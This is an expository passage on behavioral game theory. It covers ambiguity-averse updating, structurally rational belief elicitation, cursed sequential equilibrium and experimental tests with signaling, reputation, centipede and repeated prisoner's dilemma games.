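Suppose she judges each bet by its worst case. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportions of black and yellow, so she values it at $60. A bet on "red or yellow" wins with probability only 1/3 if there are no yellow balls, so she values it at $30. She chooses "black or yellow".

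Then she hears that the ball is not yellow. Her bet now wins only if the ball is black, and the other bet wins only if it is red. The probability of black could be 0, because there may be no black balls. The probability of red is at least 1/3, because 30 balls are red and at most 90 are not yellow. She now prefers the bet on "red or yellow", although both bets would have won if the ball had been yellow. By her original judgment, switching lowers the value of her bet from $60 to $30. If she foresees the switch, she would pay up to $30 to bind herself to her first choice or to avoid hearing the news.

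A player who assigned a single probability to black could not reverse her preference like this. She would prefer "black or yellow" at the start only if that probability was above 1/3, the probability of red, and she would then still prefer black after hearing that the ball was not yellow.

The cautious player's choices conflict because she has three properties that don't fit together:

- She is cautious about unknown probabilities.
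- She wants her plan to remain right as she learns more.
- After news, she considers only what can still happen, a property known as consequentialism.

She can keep her caution and her consequentialism by treating her later self as a separate player, as in Strotz's approach. She then expects to switch and takes that into account when she plans.

Games make the conflict harder to avoid. In *On Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Games*, Ellis (2018) studied games in which each player knows her own type, such as her costs, but not the others' types. Ellis assumed that the players initially differ only in their tastes for outcomes, and proved that if their plans remain right after they learn their types and they satisfy consequentialism, they act as if each had a single probability distribution over the others' types. A lone player can sometimes combine caution with consequentialism and plans that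 remain right, if her uncertainty fits the news she will receive. Players in a game receive different news, and their shared uncertainty would have to fit all of it.

*Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji, 2020) keeps both the caution and the plans that remain right, but gives up consequentialism: a player's updated beliefs may depend on what she had planned. For example, suppose she thinks the 60 unknown balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow. After she hears "not yellow", Bayes' rule gives a probability of 3/4 to all black. Red and black then have the same average chance of winning, one half, but a cautious player may prefer red because its chance can't be below 1/3. If she had planned to bet on "black or yellow", the paper's rule raises the probability of all black above 3/4, by enough to keep black her best choice.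 The paper shows that an analyst looking for strategies that remain optimal at every stage can find them all by considering only beliefs formed in this way.

The rule makes a player's beliefs depend on her original bet, which is not evidence. A player who had held the bet on "red or yellow" from the start would keep the probability at 3/4, even though she started with the same view of the urn and heard the same news.

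## Do people hold and update beliefs as the theory says?

An experimenter has to measure people's beliefs before testing whether they form them this way. For ordinary events, economists use bets. Someone who prefers a ticket that pays 1 if it rains to a sure 0.6 must think the probability of rain is at least 0.6. Bets don't work for a point that play never reaches, because nobody can settle them.

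In one equilibrium of the concert game, Ann stays home because she and Bob would both choose concert S if she went out. An experimenter cannot learn what Bob would expect of Ann after she went out by waiting for her to do so, because she never does. Asking Bob beforehand how likely she is to go out and choose S does not help either. He would answer zero, and a belief about what she would choose once out cannot be derived from that by Bayes' rule. A bet with Ann about Bob's choice gives her no reason to answer carefully, because Bob never chooses when she stays home and so the bet never pays.

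Removing Ann's option to stay home would not help, because Bob would then no longer have a forward-induction reason to expect her at concert B.

### Paying people for their plans

Siniscalchi (2022), in *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, answers with a slightly stronger notion of rationality and an experimental design that relies on it. For each of a player's information sets *h*, let μ(*h*) be her belief about the others' strategies there, and let O(*h*) be the set of their strategies that allow play to reach *h*. A perturbation of her beliefs is a sequence of probability distributions *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on over the others' strategies. Each must give every O(*h*) positive probability, and the distributions conditional on O(*h*) must approach μ(*h*). A strategy *s* is structurally rational if at least one perturbation satisfies

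*U*(*s*, *p*ₙ) ≥ *U*(*t*, *p*ₙ)

for every *n* and every alternative strategy *t*, where *U* is her expected payoff at the start of the game.

The player treats each of her turns as possible, however unlikely, and plans for it. Trembling-hand perfection is similar, but it requires a single sequence of mistakes to justify every strategy that a player uses, whereas here any sequence that fits her beliefs is enough.

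Suppose Ann can stop for 2 or go on. If she goes on, Bob either ends the game, which also gives her 2, or lets her choose between 4 and 3. She is sure that he would end it, so stopping and going on look equally good at the start. Structural rationality requires her to go on and plan to choose 4, because any chance of getting that choice would make going on worth more than 2.

Siniscalchi proves that every structurally rational strategy is also weakly sequentially rational, which means optimal wherever the strategy itself can lead. The converse holds for almost all payoffs. The experiment then works as follows:

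1. Each player privately reports a complete strategy and chooses between two tickets. Bob's first ticket pays 1 if Ann's reported strategy is to go out and choose S. His second pays 0.5 if she reports any strategy that involves going out.
2. The experimenter picks one player at random. That player plays the game against the experimenter, who carries out the others' reported strategies.
3. The chosen player gets one of three prizes with equal probability: the payoff from the game, the winnings from the ticket, or a small bonus if the player's moves match the reported strategy.

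Bob expects Ann to report that she will stay home, so both tickets seem worthless to him. If he is only sequentially rational, he is indifferent between them, and Siniscalchi constructs a sequential equilibrium in which Bob takes the second ticket even though he would be certain of S if Ann went out. A structurally rational Bob gives a small probability *e* to Ann reporting that she will go out. If he thinks she would then choose S with probability *m*, the tickets are worth about *em* and 0.5*e*, so he takes the first when *m* is above one half. The experimenter can also settle Ann's bets, because Bob reports a strategy even if she stays home.

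Siniscalchi's main theorem assumes that players are structurally rational and hold the same beliefs about reported strategies as about strategies in the original game. Under these assumptions, the design does not change their structurally rational strategies, their reports match how they would play, and each choice of ticket shows whether a belief is above or below the threshold. Without the tickets, the same result supports Selten's 1967 strategy method, in which subjects state in advance what they would do in every situation. The theorem does not cover a subject who ignores events she thinks impossible. Her choice of ticket may be arbitrary, and the experimenter could mistake it for a belief.

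Payments for beliefs can also distort choices. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, describe someone who answers a quiz question and is then paid according to how accurately she predicts whether her answer was right. If she is unsure of the right answer, she may earn more by picking one she knows is wrong and reporting that it is very likely wrong. A player could likewise choose the move whose consequences are easiest to predict. Pęski and Stewart show that experimenters can always pay people to report their expected payoff without distorting their choices, but often cannot do the same for the probability that their choice was the best one. Siniscalchi's tickets avoid the problem because they depend only on what the others report.

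### An unexpected message

In most experiments, researchers instead infer beliefs from players' moves. In two signaling games that Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt ran in 1993, the sender is one of two equally likely types and sends message I or S. The receiver sees the message but not the type, then replies. The table gives the payoffs that matter most, taken from Lin's *Essays in Behavioral Game Theory Solution Concepts* (2024). The receiver's payoffs from replies C and D are the same in both games. A third reply, E, matters here only for the intuitive criterion in the second game.

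| Sender's type and message | Receiver's payoff from C | Receiver's payoff from D | Sender's payoff after C, first game | Sender's payoff after C, second game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type 1, I** | 30 | 0 | 45 | 30 |
| **Type 1, S** | 90 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| **Type 2, I** | 30 | 45 | 30 | 30 |
| **Type 2, S** | 0 | 30 | 45 | 45 |

Each game has one sequential equilibrium in which both types send I and one in which both send S. The receiver replies C to the expected message and would punish the other with D. D is optimal only if she believes that the unexpected message probably came from type 2, giving type 1 a probability of at most 2/7 after an unexpected S and at most 1/3 after an unexpected I.

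The intuitive criterion, illustrated earlier with the Beer-Quiche game, rejects the second equilibrium in both games. In the first game, type 2 gets 45 from sending S and could get at most 30 from I. An unexpected I must therefore come from type 1, so the receiver should reply C, and type 1 gains by sending I.

By the later rounds, type 1 senders chose I 97 percent of the time in the first game and never in the second. Type 2 senders chose it 46.2 percent of the time in the first game and 44.1 percent in the second. The criterion predicts no difference between the games. Brandts and Holt suggested that some receivers are naive and think both types equally likely whatever the message. Such a receiver always replies C, which has an expected payoff of 30 against 22.5 after I and 45 against 22.5 after S. Against these receivers, type 1 does better with I in the first game and with S in the second.

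The stricter rules did better in a 1994 study by Jeffrey Banks, Colin Camerer and David Porter, who tested increasingly strict rules in games with two equilibria, only one of which passed the stricter rule. Subjects tended to settle on that equilibrium for rules up to divinity, which is somewhat stricter than the intuitive criterion. For rules stricter than divinity, the results varied from game to game.

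### Players who neglect private information

Meng-Jhang Fong, Po-Hsuan Lin and Thomas Palfrey turned the idea of naive receivers into a general theory, cursed sequential equilibrium, which forms a chapter of Lin's thesis. Players know how often others take each action on average, but partly neglect that different types act differently. After a move,

new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × belief from Bayes' rule,

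where χ, between 0 and 1, measures how "cursed" the players are. If χ is 0, the theory reduces to sequential equilibrium, and if χ is 1, players never learn anything about one another's types.

The old belief keeps a weight of at least χ even after a surprise, so the theory also restricts beliefs off the equilibrium path. In the signaling games, a receiver who starts at one half can never give type 1 a probability below χ/2. She can't justify punishing S if χ is above 4/7, or punishing I if χ is above 2/3. When χ is above 2/3, each game has only one equilibrium in pure strategies, and the receiver always replies C. Type 1 sends I in the first game and S in the second, and type 2 sends S in both.

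This matches the finding that type 1 switched and type 2 did not. But the theory predicts that type 2 never sends I, and almost half of the type 2 senders did. The experiment was also already well known when Fong, Lin and Palfrey developed the theory, so it is a weak test.

Cohen and Li's *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a rival theory in which players instead underestimate how much unseen moves depend on earlier play. They therefore reason better about events they have observed than about events they have to imagine, as subjects in some experiments do. In Cohen and Li's trading games, by contrast, cursed sequential equilibrium predicts that players behave the same whether they move simultaneously or in turn.

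### Reputations

Camerer and Keith Weigelt tested sequential equilibrium in 1988 with a borrower who met eight lenders in turn. A lender got 10 for refusing a loan, 40 if the borrower repaid, and −100 if he did not. The borrower had a 0.33 probability of being honest, meaning his payoffs made him prefer to repay. A dishonest borrower got 150 from keeping the money and 60 from repaying, but could repay early loans to seem honest.

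The last lender should lend only if the borrower is honest with probability at least 110/140, or 0.79. Earlier lenders can lend at lower probabilities, because dishonest borrowers sometimes repay to protect their reputation. Going backward from the last lender, the thresholds fall to 0.62, 0.49, 0.38 and 0.30, which are successive powers of 0.79. Since the probability that the borrower is honest starts at 0.33, the first four lenders should always lend, and dishonest borrowers should start to default at random on the fourth.

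Play roughly followed this pattern, with trust early on and defaults towards the end. The fit was better if lenders thought that a dishonest borrower had a 17 percent chance of behaving like an honest one, whatever payoffs the experimenter set. Camerer and Weigelt called this a "homemade prior". It raises the initial probability to 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.17 = 0.44, which is enough for a fifth lender to lend for certain. They chose the 17 percent to fit the data, so the result shows only that sequential equilibrium can describe the behavior after the fact.

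Reputation also matters in the centipede game, which Richard McKelvey and Palfrey first ran as an experiment in 1992. In their version with four turns, the players' payoffs are (4, 1), (2, 8), (16, 4) or (8, 32) if somebody takes at the first, second, third or fourth turn, and (64, 16) if nobody does. Under backward induction, the first player takes at once, but only about 7 percent of games ended that way.

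One explanation is that some first players are altruists, who want the largest total payoff and always pass. The second player does at least as well by passing if the probability *m* of facing an altruist satisfies 32*m* + 4(1 − *m*) ≥ 8, that is, if *m* is at least 1/7. If 5 percent of first players are altruists, selfish first players pass about 32 percent of the time in equilibrium, so that a pass raises *m* to exactly 1/7. But about 65 percent of games should still end at the first turn.

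Cursedness widens the gap. If χ is 0.5, a pass moves the second player's belief only half as far as Bayes' rule implies. Selfish first players can then pass only 17 percent of the time if a pass is to bring *m* to 1/7, so 79 percent of games should end at once. If players instead thought that more than one first player in seven was an altruist, every selfish first player would pass at the first turn.

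Whether passing counts against the theory therefore depends on what the players want and what they believe about each other. In *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy asked subjects about both and found that selfish players pass early because they correctly expect altruists to pass back. Their behavior fits sequential rationality and accurate beliefs, but it contradicts the assumption that all players care only about their own money and know that the others do too.

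Studies of chess players support the same conclusion. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2009 that grandmasters always stopped at the first turn of the centipede game. Two years later, Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found that chess players almost never did. But many of their players reasoned backward correctly in a race to 100, in which two players take turns adding small numbers to a total and whoever reaches 100 wins. One player can force a win in this game whatever the other does, so beliefs about the opponent don't matter.

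### Players who expect others to reason less

In the dirty-faces game, Ann and Bob each see whether the other's face is dirty but can't see their own. They learn that at least one face is dirty, and in each round both must say whether they think their own face is dirty. Lin reports that 80 to 90 percent of subjects who see a clean face claim at once that their own is dirty. If Ann sees a dirty face, she should wait. If Bob then makes no claim, she should infer that he also saw a dirty face and claim in the next round that hers is dirty. Only about half of subjects make this inference and act on it.

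Players who wait may be reasoning badly, or they may doubt that the other person managed the first step. Suppose Ann initially thinks her face is equally likely to be clean or dirty. She expects Bob to claim 85 percent of the time if he sees that her face is clean, and never if he sees that it is dirty. His silence then raises her probability of being dirty to 1/(1 + 0.15) = 0.87, not to 1. If the penalty for a wrong claim is large enough, she is right to wait.

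In the dynamic cognitive hierarchy solution, by Lin and Palfrey, each player has a level of sophistication. Level-0 players choose at random among the actions available at each turn. Players at each higher level believe that everyone else is at a level below their own, with those lower levels in their true relative proportions. They update these beliefs by Bayes' rule as they watch the others move, and choose the best reply at every turn. Because level-0 players might do anything, no move has probability zero, so players can apply Bayes' rule even after a surprising move.

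The theory predicts that players' choices can depend on how an experimenter collects them. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes an example with six turns. A player who takes at turn *j* gets 1 + 0.8(*j* − 1), and the other player gets 1 less. If nobody takes, the first player gets 5.8 and the second 4.8. In a pilot study, the average level was 1.25, so a level-2 player thinks her opponent is at level 0 with probability 4/9 and at level 1 with probability 5/9. A level-1 second player passes twice and takes at turn 6. Should a level-2 first player take 4.2 at turn 5, or pass?

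- **The players move turn by turn.** A level-0 opponent would have passed twice with probability 1/4, so the probability that he is at level 0 falls from 4/9 to 1/6. He will take at turn 6 with probability 11/12, which leaves her 4. Otherwise she gets 5.8. Passing is worth 4.15, so she takes.
- **Each player chooses one of four plans in advance.** The plans are to take at the first, second or third opportunity, or never. A level-0 opponent now chooses each plan with probability 1/4, so half of them are still in the game at turn 5. She gives level 0 a probability of 2/7, and passing is worth 4.26. She plans never to take.

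Nash equilibrium and its refinements predict that the first player takes at the first turn in both cases. Hu and colleagues had 192 people play six centipede games each way, and a third way in which they stated a move for every turn. Games ended at turn 4.00 on average when people chose among four plans and at turn 3.86 with either of the other methods. The differences are in the predicted direction and statistically significant, but small. The researchers had chosen three games in which the theory predicted a large effect and three in which it predicted a small one, but the effects were no larger in the first group.

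Comparing statistical models shows which assumption causes more of the misfit. The table gives each model's log-likelihood for all choices combined, and values closer to zero mean a better fit.

| Model | Do players always choose the best reply? | Do players hold correct beliefs about one another's strategies? | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy | Yes, above level 0 | No | −4,270 |
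| Logit equilibrium | No, better actions are only more likely | Yes | −3,986 |
| Cognitive hierarchy with logit choices | No | No | −3,927 |

Allowing noisy choices improves the hierarchy model by 343 points, while replacing equilibrium beliefs with a hierarchy improves the logit model by only 59. When subjects stated a move for every turn, the gain from the hierarchy was not statistically significant. In these games, assuming that people always choose the best reply worsens the models more than assuming that their beliefs are correct.

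### Asking for beliefs and choices together

Experimenters can test the two assumptions separately by asking subjects what they believe and checking whether their choices fit those beliefs. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, did this in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where two players choose again and again between cooperating and defecting. Subjects' beliefs about the other player's next action were mostly accurate, and their own strategies made sense given the beliefs about longer-run strategies that the researchers inferred from them. However, an earlier version of the paper reports that subjects were too pessimistic early on when the game had no fixed end, and too optimistic late in the game when it did.

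Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, had 394 students play 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each game had a three in four chance of continuing after every round. At the start of each game, a student chose one of ten complete strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. In the first and last games, the students also earned money for accurate guesses about how often others chose each strategy. In the first game, about a quarter chose a best reply to their own reported beliefs, and about half chose a strategy worth at least 95 percent as much as the best reply.

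The students' beliefs changed with experience. The number in groups whose typical belief made all ten strategies about equally likely, as a level-1 player would think, fell from 187 in the first game to 113 in the last. Allowing for some error, the share of students whose beliefs and choices fitted only level 1 fell from 14.7 to 7.6 percent, while the share that fitted only level 2 rose from 20.1 to 32.7 percent. About a third fitted neither level in the last game. The students reported these beliefs before play began, so the data show how well they responded to their initial expectations, not how they revised those expectations after a surprise.
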